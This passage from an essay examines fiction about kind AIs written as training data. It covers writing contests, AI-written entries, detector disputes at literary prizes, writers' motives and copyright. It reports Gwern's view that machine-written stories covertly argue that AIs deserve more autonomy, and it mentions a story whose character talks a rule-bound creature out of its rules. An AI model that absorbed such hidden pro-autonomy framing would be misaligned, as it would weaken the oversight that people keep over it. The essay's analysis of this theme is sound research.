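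Stories that reach a developer through the open web may also have to pass the automatic filters that developers use to discard text they consider poor. A filter that favours textbooks and reference works could reject good short stories along with bad ones. Contest organisers do not appear to have tested their entries against such filters.

Good writing could still matter indirectly, because people write about stories that stay with them. Decades of reviews, essays, jokes and arguments about HAL 9000 probably account for more of the presence of *2001: A Space Odyssey* in training data than its script does. A dull story about a kind AI adds only its own few thousand words to a corpus, because nobody writes about it.

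## Are people still writing the stories, and does it matter?

At least one of the six winners of Hyperstition for Good used a language model to write their story, which CaML allowed. The person who entered "The Uncertainty Log" described it as "almost entirely Claude, just with my targeted prompting".

The author's forum post includes the story but not the prompt, so readers can't tell who came up with the goats or the AI that logs its doubts. The competition's website, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, asked entrants for a concrete scenario and told them "Your argument is the skeleton." An entrant who followed this advice would have supplied a setting, a species and perhaps a principle, such as BERGER's refusal to treat the absence of suffering as proof of a good life.

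Claude wrote nearly everything else. BERGER stops breeding from first-time mothers because their kids play slightly less than others. When a goat is dying, it keeps her favourite companions nearby. It gives its confidence in each judgement as a percentage, including 78% for its whole idea of welfare. The inspector's form has no box for any of this, so she settles on "Exceeds Standards". These details make the story worth reading, and they probably came from the model. The person's other contribution was deciding that the story was good enough to enter.

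Machine-generated text had won a literary prize before. Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* repeats a 2023 report that Shen Yang, a professor in Beijing, used 66 prompts to generate a science fiction story of over 40,000 Chinese characters in about three hours. An excerpt won second prize in a competition in Jiangsu, which one of the judges had encouraged him to enter.

### Prizes that exclude AI

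Contests that want only human writing now have trouble showing that their entries are human-written. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize announced its five regional winners for 2026 in mid-May. Within days, readers accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". Somebody ran the story through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed all of it as machine-written. The company then checked every regional winner since 2012 and reported strong signs of AI in three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025 (Pangram, 2026).

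Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of the magazine *Granta*, which printed the winning stories, asked Claude about Nazir's story, and it answered that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes her remark that there was "a certain irony" in AI being the best tool for revealing AI. A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence, though, because nobody had measured how often it is wrong about such questions.

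The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month on a review. According to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026), it talked to all five winners about how they worked, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. On 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation delayed opening the 2027 competition until January to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026).

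The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar case in the autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe. The organisers interviewed him and studied his drafts and their metadata. They found that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), and let the award stand. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize will now ask publishers and shortlisted writers for declarations about AI. By contrast, the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped a book by the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after investigating him, though he denied using AI.

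### What a detector can establish

Pangram divides a text into segments and reports the share it classifies as machine-written. A score of 100% means that Pangram flagged every segment, but those flags can still be wrong.

Mistakes seem to be rare. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) cites a test by University of Chicago economists in which Pangram wrongly flagged at most one human text in 200. Even at that rate, the Commonwealth Foundation could have wrongly accused up to 39 people if it had screened 7,806 human-written entries.

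Pangram would be very unlikely to wrongly flag three of five winners if its errors were independent. They may be related, because the same panel chose all five stories, and a taste for dense figurative prose could favour features that mislead a detector. However, The Argument notes that Pangram flagged none of the roughly 65 winners from before 2025, even though similar panels, presumably with similar tastes, chose them.

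The accused writers this year were all nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The best-known evidence is a 2023 Stanford study, which found that many detectors misclassified the work of non-native writers. NPR points out that the study predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. This answers part of the complaint, but even an accurate detector can do unequal harm if people mostly use it on writers they already doubt.

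The evidence from the reviews also has limits. Drafts and timestamps can show that somebody worked on a text for many hours, but they are weaker evidence of where each sentence came from, because a writer can copy a chatbot's text by hand. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), published before the full review, questioned how the foundation could have confirmed that nobody used AI. It recommends checking every candidate with a detector and sending flagged stories to human experts. In both disputes, the organisers saw far more of the evidence than the public did and cleared the writers, and the public evidence is not enough to overturn their decisions.

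A sponsor collecting training text has an easier task than a prize jury. It can leave out a suspicious story without accusing anyone, and losing one good story in 200 hardly matters. Machine stories that pass as human are a bigger problem. In one study, researchers trained a model further to imitate human style, and the detection rate for its creative writing fell from 97% to 3%, so a low score is little protection against a determined cheat. *Hyperstition for Animals*, the contest that required people to write every word, lists no method of checking. Its prizes were $100, so it could hardly afford month-long reviews.

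### How much alike machine stories are

This checking is worthwhile only if human authorship adds something to the corpus, and it may add variety. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories by people with machine versions of each. One model worked out the premise of each human story, and five others, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot, used the premises to write more than 51,000 stories. Stories in the whole collection, human and machine, averaged about 4,750 words.

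The team then had a model answer 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time, and trained a classifier to tell human stories from machine ones using only the answers. Without the questions about style, the classifier scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives human and machine stories equal weight. When the team had Gemini remove clichés and overwritten passages from some of its own stories, the score fell by less than two points. The difference is therefore largely in how models construct a story, which light editing doesn't change.

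| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

"The Uncertainty Log" mostly fits the machine column. It follows one visit from arrival to departure, has no subplot, and ends with the inspector thinking through the moral.

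Machine stories also resembled each other more than human stories did. The five models formed a cluster, and human stories lay on average 22% further from the human average than machine stories did from their own model's average. For 58% of the premises, the human version was the most unusual of the six, against 17% by chance. Unlike the 22% figure, the 58% figure probably exaggerates the gap. Russell and colleagues measured how unusual a story was by its distance from its 25 nearest neighbours, and five sixths of the possible neighbours were machine stories, so a machine story was more likely to have close neighbours.

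There are other reasons for caution. The human authors had all published in books, so they were probably better than most entrants to a small contest. Each model worked from a premise that another model had reconstructed, which may have left out whatever was odd about the original. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) adds that automated measures of diversity may miss distinctions that human readers notice, and that StoryScope's questions about perspective don't fully capture who tells a story and from whose point of view. Pangram gave the project free computing, and the project's lead author has interned there.

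Still, studies using other methods had similar results. Russell and colleagues cite work by Nina Beguš, who found more cultural nuance, emotional ambiguity and unexpected twists in people's stories than in GPT's. They also cite an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which help from AI made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group more alike. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern blames post-training, arguing that a model trained towards the answers people prefer loses much of its range and its output starts to sound the same.

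Readers do not always prefer human work. Another study that Russell and colleagues cite found that readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, a blind comparison of ChatGPT with published authors, Lawrence (2025) warned that AI does best at very short fiction and falls apart at greater length. Sponsors of training text have mostly asked for short pieces, where AI is strongest.

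### A contest to make machine fiction good

Aaron Silverbook and Gwern set out to improve AI-written fiction with the 2026 Hyperstition Unslop contest. "Slop" is slang for careless machine output. Applicants had to explain what was wrong with AI-written fiction, give a theory of how to fix it, describe their technical setup and show some work. The first round of cuts removed about a hundred people, and a second removed more.

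*Machining Friction*, an essay by one of the entrants who got through, reproduces the rules. The organisers bought each remaining entrant a subscription to Claude or another model of their choice. Entrants had until 30 April to submit a story of under 10,000 words, and nobody could edit it after the model produced it. The organisers wanted inventive "harnesses", systems of prompts and programs that make a model plan, draft and revise by itself, rather than someone pasting in a Hemingway story and asking for the same thing set on Mars.

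Under these rules people couldn't write the final prose, but they could still work hard on it. One finalist wrote on The Motte, a discussion forum, that he went through dozens of rounds of adjustment and read hundreds of thousands of tokens of machine prose. He said that giving the model a large collection of his own writing to refer to made the difference. He won $500, which he thought was just about enough for the effort. One of his stories made him sob, though another reader couldn't find a plot in it.

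The winning story, "The June", is about a man who can turn experiences into food. Worse experiences make better dishes, so he leaves his wife in order to cook the best one. The Common Reader quotes Gwern as saying that he was "not upset" to have spent time on the best entries, and that careful editing might make them worth rereading. Readers on The Motte were harsher. One complained that almost every sentence contained a figure of speech and that many of these made no sense.

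### The stories inside the stories

The unplanned AI allegories struck Gwern more than anything else about the contest. In his reading, they are typically about how powerless AIs are and why AIs morally ought to have more autonomy. He called this "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. Most of the judges had not noticed the allegories while reading. On rereading a story about an autistic elf, for example, Gwern interpreted the elf as a prediction machine that has to generate endless text to do what other elves do naturally with their bodies.

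*2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, contains Gwern's fullest reading of a single story. "The Tallyman" is urban horror about a supernatural debt collector. The collector sounds like a clerk who has offered help ten thousand times, and a character gets round it by arguing from its own rules, much as users talk chatbots out of theirs. It seems to feel something close to regret but can't show mercy. "I cannot take less than I am owed," it says. The characters conclude that they should prepare better and bind such creatures more tightly. Gwern thinks the reader is meant to see the irony and to prefer giving the creature good values and more freedom.

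Other readers were not convinced. One agreed that the Tallyman stands for an AI but couldn't find the moral, since the Tallyman's rules appear to be its own and nothing in the story suggests it should be free of them. Another thought the obsession was the reader's, and said Senator McCarthy would have found communist allegories in half of the same stories.

Some of the AI themes may also have come from the entrants. The entrant behind *Machining Friction* planned to build her system around a collection of AI theory and research, plus her own essays on the subject, so its stories would almost certainly involve AI. Gwern suspects instead that small biases in a model add up over many tokens and revisions until the story drifts towards the model's usual themes.

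This would be fairly easy to test. Russell and colleagues have released their 51,336 machine stories, and the human originals are in published books. Readers who didn't know which were which could mark every story that seemed to be about a constrained servant or machine, and say whether it sided with the servant. If they marked human stories just as often, we would learn more about readers, or about fiction, than about language models.

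If Gwern is right, machine-written stories about kind, dependable AIs could also teach a model that an AI's limits are an injustice. A search for words about AI would miss this theme in a story about an elf, and the contest's own judges missed it too. The bias could build up if each generation of models learned from stories that the last one wrote. Even "The Uncertainty Log" raises some of this concern, because it openly shows an AI whose judgement is better than the regulator's, although the competition's brief may explain that.

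There are two reasons not to be too alarmed. Anthropic used stories written by Claude to reduce misbehaviour in its models, so any hidden themes in those stories did not cancel the benefit. And when CaML trained models to care about animals, documents that didn't mention AI had less effect than documents about AI assistants, which suggests that an allegory with no AI in it may not teach a model much about itself. But neither experiment measured the models' attitudes towards their own limits, which would be the worry if Gwern's reading is right.

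### Can varied prompts replace varied writers?

The first argument for using machines is that their text costs hundreds of times less than human writing, so a sponsor can get far more of it. A model can also apply the same brief to ten thousand stories and revise any that break it. If a sponsor wanted an AI character that always accepts correction, getting that from a thousand people would take a lot of editing, because many of them would have their own ideas about the character.

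The organisers of Hyperstition for Good explained in *Make the future non-human beings deserve* that they relied on human prompts for variety. CaML also removes documents that are too similar to others when it builds its training sets.

StoryScope indirectly tests whether human prompts are enough. Its premises came from more than ten thousand human stories, a wider range of ideas than any contest is likely to collect, yet the stories models wrote from them still clustered together. Human prompts can evidently change what a story is about without much changing how a model tells it.

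Stating the theme, keeping events in order and giving the hero clear morals make a story predictable, but they may also make its lesson easier for a model to learn during training, as CaML's work on very short passages suggests. However, a model whose only examples of good AIs come from tidy plots might behave well only in situations that resemble those plots. Real work is closer to the messier human stories, with several things going on at once and no narrator to explain what matters.

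### A comparison of equals

Nobody has yet tested human stories as training text, and StoryScope's method of pairing stories would suit such a test. Researchers would start by commissioning about 2,000 human stories of 2,000 words each. The brief would specify the kind of AI character, the dilemma and what the AI decides, and leave everything else to the author. The stories would total about four million words, roughly as many as CaML used to change a small model, and would cost about $320,000 at the professional rate.

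A language model would then write two more sets of the same size, one using the premise of each human story and the other using premises it invented from the same brief. The researchers would take copies of one model from the same point before post-training, train each copy on a different set, and then give them all identical post-training. They would repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

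Comparing the human stories with the machine stories on the same premises would show what human prose adds, and comparing the two machine sets would show what human ideas add. The tests should include situations unlike any in the stories, where variety ought to help most. They should also include questions about shutdown and the models' own autonomy, in case Gwern's allegories affect the answers.

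The researchers would also have to be sure that people had written the human set. They could ask for drafts and run a detector over every story, or they could avoid the problem, as Russell and colleagues did, by using stories written before ChatGPT existed. That would be cheaper, but the writers would not have followed a common brief, and the model's training data would probably include many of the stories.

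## Why do some writers take part and others refuse?

No organiser appears to have surveyed entrants about why they took part. The best evidence is a handful of interviews that the Future of Life Institute recorded with winners of its own contest, and posts by people who entered other contests. People who lost, or who read the rules and decided not to enter, have left almost no record.

### Money, fun and a hard problem

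Most organisers offer money, but few entrants mention it. Mako Yass, who won the 2022 worldbuilding contest, told the Future of Life Institute that "being offered this bounty" had helped him think of a possible answer to the rivalry between states over AI. He entered mainly because other people had called the brief impossible. He thought they had a good point but saw flaws in their argument. Complaints like those on the Effective Altruism Forum may therefore have encouraged him to enter.

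Winners speaking on a sponsor's podcast have little reason to dwell on the prize, but the writer Daniel Pinchbeck was blunter about entering the Future Vision XPRIZE. In *NUMINA*, he calls the prize a "jackpot" and says institutions have often refused to fund his work. AI tools let him make a science fiction trailer without a studio or a budget, and he couldn't resist using them even though he feels "queasy" about AI.

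The seven Cambridge researchers behind "Core Central" mostly told the Future of Life Institute how much they had enjoyed themselves. Although they were busy academics, most of them came to most of the meetings. They often chatted for so long that they made little progress until the deadline was close. Lara Mani, who brought the team together, studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, so the contest suited her research. It also let her work with colleagues she rarely saw, while they were all working from home because of the pandemic.

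*AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* says the contest attracted both regular fiction writers and people new to fiction. The newcomers may have wanted practice or a deadline to make them finish something, but nobody seems to have asked them why they entered.

One entrant in the Unslop contest, who wrote *Machining Friction*, was attracted by the chance to build a system that would write her story. She wanted the system itself to be a work of art and cared less about any particular story it produced. She entered even though she argued that language models "ought not to be artists".

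### Something to aim for

Several entrants wanted to give other people a future to work towards. Yass said that before the contest he had seen no solution to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would do the right thing. He came up with one idea by working out what a better result would require, though he admits it may fail. He thinks a vivid picture of an ambitious plan helps people believe they could carry it out.

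Mani works at a centre that studies threats to humanity, and she had rarely tried to write hopefully about the future. Her team found this so unfamiliar that they held back for much of the process. She believes hope can motivate people and counteract fear, as long as the writer also discusses the risks.

One of her teammates complained that optimism has a bad reputation because people associate it with "a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism", and wanted more varied visions of how AI could improve the world. Some people may therefore write hopeful fiction partly because they dislike the hopeful stories they already know.

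### Writing a future one doesn't expect

Entrants don't have to believe their own stories. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, won a third place in the worldbuilding contest with "Hall of Mirrors", created with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. In their version of 2045, narrower AI systems have sorted people into separate media bubbles and elected governments have lost much of their power, but daily life is fairly comfortable. The only AGI, Siren, remains in quarantine at DeepMind, and its keepers monitor anyone who hears its music.

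In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar called his own scenario "extremely contrived". He found it very hard to believe that AGI could arrive even as fast as it does in the story and that people would still be cautious enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He thought releasing AGI safely would take thousands of years' worth of progress in philosophy, and that nobody could fit this into twenty years. People in his story survive because they let Siren have almost no effect on the world. He also thought his imagined society had a more than 70%, and perhaps more than 80%, chance of collapsing before it reached the state he described.

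Vassar's best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would develop much more slowly than in his story. The contest's rules required AGI by 2040, so he wrote about a faster timetable than he expected and added enough good luck for the story to end well. He tried to avoid assumptions with less than about a one in ten chance of coming true.

He had fun and found the work made some of his ideas more concrete. He also wanted to show that somebody could make a serious and competent attempt at imagining a realistic, optimistic future. He thought most young people assumed everything was falling apart and had stopped believing that anyone could really know things.

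Readers can't tell from a winning world how likely its author thinks it is. Yass, too, put his most serious doubt in an appendix.

### The case for an AI reader

The worldbuilding entrants were writing for people, but a few well-known writers have since argued that anyone who publishes online should treat AI models as part of the audience. Gwern warns in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stay silent erase their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in training corpora, and he publishes his code with long explanations so that models become more useful to him.

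Gwern thinks this is an unusually good time to write, because text published now could influence models that later learn mostly from material they generate themselves. He sees signs that his own writing has already influenced models. They sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern", and janus attributes this to Gwern's early, sympathetic writing about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

In an interview quoted in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Gwern compared writing to "voting on the future of the shoggoth". People who work on AI nickname language models "shoggoths", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

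In a Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) gave writers more worldly reasons to teach models what they know. He uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects other people to follow, so even a slight change in a model's views could affect many people. He also suggested being nice to models in case they favour people who treat them well, as scholars tend to cite those who cite them, though he admitted this was conjecture. Finally, he offered writers a kind of immortality, since their great-grandchildren could learn what they thought from a model that had read enough of their work.

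Gwern and Cowen mainly want models to absorb a writer's own ideas and personality, whereas hopeful AI fiction gives a model an invented character to copy. *A million authors of alignment*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, is closer to a call for stories. It suggests that communities write about how an AI assistant should behave, and that developers use this writing in midtraining. The writers would gain some influence over open-weight models, which anyone can download but few people can change much.

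At least one person already writes to give AIs more positive role models. In a comment on a Transformer article, the owner of the newsletter "Academy for Synthetic Citizens" said it was meant to do this. The newsletter also aims to show human readers plausible ways for people and AGI to live together.

### Scott Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and funded Silverbook's novels, is much less enthusiastic. In *Writing For The AIs*, he accepts that teaching models facts is useful, but expects that within a few years they will review evidence as well as he does.

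Alexander thinks it would be harder to change what models believe. If he wrote a good essay defending atheism, companies would probably still train their models to be neutral about religion. Even if they didn't, one essay among thousands of years of argument would barely affect a model that averaged everything it had read. A much more intelligent model that reasoned through the question itself wouldn't need the essay. Writing for AI therefore makes sense only if models can recognise a good argument but couldn't yet work it out themselves. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would lead to that result.

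Some people hope that a future AI will use their writing to recreate them, an idea that gives Alexander "the creeps". He also hates it when models imitate his style. He is uneasy about pushing an AI towards his own values, because he believes people should be free to decide how to live, and he wonders how much influence his "dead hand" should have over his descendants' lives. A man with good connections at major companies invited him to suggest books for a training collection, but he couldn't think of any.

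A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that models have to reach human-level ability before they exceed it, and that good writing could help them get there. The blogger Sean Goedecke mostly sides with Alexander. Goedecke writes partly to get his ideas into training data early, so that models will repeat them to other people, but he thinks writing to shape a model's personality is pointless.

Alexander's argument is stronger against essays than against stories about AI characters. A capable model might settle a question about religion by reasoning, but a story about a kind AI gives an example of behaviour, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that the effect of such examples can survive later training. Alexander's point about the mass of other text applies to a single story posted online, but much less to a collection that a developer has agreed to train on.

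### Writers who don't want an AI reader

In The American Scholar, Dan Kagan-Kans points out that this debate treats writing as a way to deliver information. Public relations specialists now advise clients to use a clear structure and plenty of headings so that chatbots will pick up their work, advice that is of little use to a novelist.

Kagan-Kans thinks writers' attitudes will depend on what they want from a reader. Those who want their work analysed may be satisfied with an AI reader, and he has found Claude "disquietingly decent" at understanding his own work. Those who write to make readers laugh or cry have much less to gain from a reader that may feel nothing. He says writing a novel for AI sounds "horrible", though perhaps less so than writing one for nobody.

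He also has the impression that discussing AI is one of the things literary writers dislike most. If he is right, this may help explain why Dearnaley's call on LessWrong attracted essays and progress reports but no stories written by people. The forum also probably has few novelists among its readers.

Some authors object to AI training on their work, whatever its purpose. Gwern acknowledges that people may have moral objections and that publishing lets models identify anonymous authors from their style, but he thinks those who are "opting-out and going dark" are short-sighted or too afraid of risk. Kagan-Kans is more sympathetic and calls the wish to be forgotten honourable and possibly a right, but he concludes that anyone determined to avoid digital resurrection would have to stop writing.

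An author who takes part and later changes their mind has few practical options, which gives a cautious writer good reason to refuse at the start. The critic Jo Lindsay Walton explains that a well-trained model does not normally store exact copies of its training texts, so it is difficult to prove that a particular work was among them. Walton writes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that definitively removing one short paragraph from GPT-4 would mean retraining it from scratch, which would in effect cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

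A commission could satisfy authors whose main complaint is that companies take their work without asking or paying, but not those who oppose the technology itself. The human-only contest *Hyperstition for Animals* was a worse deal than a commission, since anyone outside the top ten would give their work away.

Other writers reject the idea that better stories would make AI safer. The science fiction writer who rejected it in a reply to Transformer added that knowing how to be good implies knowing how to be bad. This writer's solution is to hold off building AGI until somebody has solved the alignment or control problem. A writer who believes that has little reason to write stories about kind AIs for the training data.

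### Is hopeful fiction marketing?

Pinchbeck entered the Future Vision XPRIZE because, like the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, he believes people can't run away from new technologies and should use them deliberately. But he called the contest "marketing designed to promote the possible benefits of technology and AI" while public discontent was growing. He named Google and Salesforce among its sponsors and expected many people to oppose it for ideological reasons. He also called XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis's favourable view of surveillance "hideous".

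Pinchbeck's entry, *NUMINA*, includes some of his criticism. It imagines a civilisation six hundred years from now that has ended disease and scarcity and made AI a shared public resource. A captain it abandoned on a distant planet tries to rewrite history and rule the universe, and the heroine stops him by helping him face his grief. Pinchbeck's moral is that empathy and restraint matter far more than computing power. An entrant can evidently accept a sponsor's tools and still question its faith in technology.

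XPRIZE does not appear to have answered him, but Diamandis has been open about wanting to make people more hopeful. So both men agree that the contest is meant to persuade, and they disagree about whether that is a public service.

The charge of marketing fits the Future of Life Institute less well, because it has also paid for warnings about superintelligence. On its podcast, the institute tells listeners that the imagined worlds are not positions it endorses.

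### When a brief becomes propaganda

A sponsor can also change a story's message by framing it. In *AI 2041* (2021), the technologist Kai-Fu Lee introduces each story by the novelist Chen Qiufan and follows it with an essay. Walton considers Chen a cautious optimist, but thinks Lee's confidence in technological solutions leads him to play down the doubts in the stories and in effect rewrite the stories. Contest organisers have similar power when they choose the winning stories and write the material around them.

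Walton also argues that fiction about thinking, feeling machines, including machines that rebel, distracts readers from harms unlike anything a human character would do, such as surveillance, lost jobs, economic inequality and the environmental damage from computing. The worldbuilding contest partly met this objection by including a question about how long the richest and poorest people lived, but a brief that calls only for a kind AI character doesn't address it.

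Writers also censor themselves. Vassar consulted Franklin about what readers would find too strange or unacceptable, and they left out a plot about US election fraud that Vassar considered realistic but Franklin thought was too political. Nothing in Vassar's account suggests that the institute asked them to remove it.

The organisers of Hyperstition for Good were open about wanting to give future models particular values. In *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, they describe their approach to AI companies as "transparent and collaborative" and invite criticism. This answers the charge that they are secretly manipulating training data. But their website told writers to keep the project's purpose out of the stories, so anyone who found a story elsewhere would not know why it existed.

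Contreras Malagón, who wrote two texts for the project, accepted the invitation to criticise it. He attacked the scoring and also tried the texts on three chatbots. He reported that the highest-scoring texts produced "passive compliance" or reclassification, while lower-scoring ones led to structured ethical reasoning. One person's tests on finished chatbots are weak evidence about what training on the texts would do, but they raise the possibility that a project meant to teach compassion could reward agreement instead.

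*A million authors of alignment* suggests collecting stories from many communities, without reducing them to a short list of rules, to avoid imposing one sponsor's view. The stories would still have to show desirable AI behaviour, and organisers could moderate and filter them. Contributors would have more influence than under a narrow brief, but organisers would still decide which visions of a good AI to leave out.

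## Who owns the stories, and what allows a developer to train on them?

An organiser needs the authors' agreement before it can offer their stories to an AI company. In nearly every country, copyright protects a story as soon as somebody writes it down, without registration or notice. Other people then generally need permission to copy it. Training involves copying, because a developer has to download a text before a model can learn from it.

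Posting a story on a public website lets people read it but doesn't give them a licence, which is permission to do something copyright would otherwise forbid. This applies even to the essays from Hyperstition for Animals' *Writing Competition*, which the organisers intend as training data. Whisper House Press warns authors in its *Featured Stories 2026 Publisher-Author Contract* that automated systems beyond its control may access stories on its site, but that warning doesn't license anyone to train on them.

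### What contests and magazines ask for

Under Roger Dearnaley's call on LessWrong, writers can either waive copyright on a new story or give everyone permission to use it for training aligned AI models. Contributors who link to an older story only have to note who owns it, so the collection could include stories that nobody has cleared for training.

Until the embargo ended on 1 June 2026, CaML allowed people to use the six winning stories from Hyperstition for Good only for internal research, evaluation, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or alignment work. After that, the stories were under CC0, a waiver in which an author gives up copyright as far as the law allows.

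The rest of the entries are less straightforward. The organisers' announcement, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, named no licence and told visitors they didn't need to log in. CaML had to contact the winners to pay them, so it could easily have got their agreement. If the website didn't ask the other entrants for permission when they submitted, CaML may have no way of asking them now.

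The Future of Life Institute included no copyright terms on its worldbuilding contest page. Unless entrants agreed to other terms elsewhere, each team still owns its world. A developer who wanted to train on "Core Central" would probably need permission from all seven of its authors, because British law requires joint owners to agree on a licence.

XPRIZE's announcement of the Future Vision contest gave no licence terms and referred entrants to separate rules. The rules of its other contests vary. XPRIZE's *Terms and Conditions* for a different campaign gave the foundation a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use submissions in practically any way. That licence is broad enough to cover training, though its drafters may not have had training in mind. HeroX's *Designing the Abundant Clean Energy XPRIZE Competition Challenge-Specific Agreement* let entrants keep ownership of their work, with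 one exception. A developer who wants to train on the 2,500 film outlines would therefore have to check the Future Vision rules.

Literary prizes usually ask for fewer rights. Writers of the Future's *Writer Contest Rules* let entrants keep all rights. World History Encyclopedia's *Ink of Ages Fiction Prize* takes a perpetual publishing licence only from shortlisted authors and deletes unpublished submissions within 18 months. A contest run this way couldn't supply its losing entries, which are most of the entries, as training text.

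A fiction magazine cannot license a story to an AI company if it never acquired the rights that company would want. The *Contract Template* of PodCastle, a fantasy fiction podcast, covers first publication, an audio version and an online archive. The author keeps every other right, so PodCastle could not sell a developer permission to train on the text. PodCastle releases its recordings under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence, but the contract specifies that this licence covers only the audio performance, so a developer cannot transcribe an episode and treat the story as free to use.

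Authors can also ask for an explicit ban. *AI Model Clauses*, published by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, includes a clause that gives a publisher no AI rights unless the contract expressly grants them. Writers still seem to negotiate such clauses one at a time. Writer Beware's *Contract Controversy and Change at Must Read Magazines* (2025) examined ten contracts from the new owner of *Asimov's*, *Analog* and three other magazines, and found that one had an added clause about AI training. One author exchanged roughly 50 emails with the company before he got a contract he could accept. A developer who wanted to license a magazine's back issues might have to check each story's contract.

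A ban on AI training in a magazine's contract binds the magazine, but not a developer who copies the story from its website, since the developer never signed the contract. Against the developer, the author would have to rely on copyright law.

### What American courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one that does something new with the work, helps the defendant on the first factor. The second and third factors weigh against a developer who trains on a short story, because fiction gets strong protection and the developer copies the whole story. Most of the argument is about purpose and market effect.

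Developers won two rulings in San Francisco in June 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors offered too little evidence that its models damaged the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence could often win, since a model can flood the market with competing work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge.

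In a third case, the developer lost. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for the research service Westlaw. In February 2025 a trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them, according to the ABA Journal. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

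The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross had used Westlaw's work to build a competing product. The judges also stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling should worry chatbot makers, but Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges were wrong to protect the headnotes and did a disservice to fair use.

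A developer who trains on a story about a kind AI in order to improve a chatbot's character should be in a much better position than Ross, because the author wrote the story for people to read and the chatbot isn't a substitute for it. A company that used the same story to build a tool for writing science fiction would be closer to Ross's position.

The next big decision may come from Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked him in September to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In one of them, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI companies already buy licences for training text, so taking it without paying harms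 a real market. If the court agrees, authors who sell stories for training would have a stronger case than authors who give them away. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits in November, according to Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

### The Anthropic settlement

The Bartz case ended in the largest copyright settlement on record. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a judge approved it on 20 July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files.

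The payment is for acquiring and copying books, and it doesn't give Anthropic a licence for future use. Authors gave up only their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later training or over any model's output. Anthropic also stated that no commercially released model had either pirate collection in its training corpus. The settlement therefore doesn't establish a price for training on a story.

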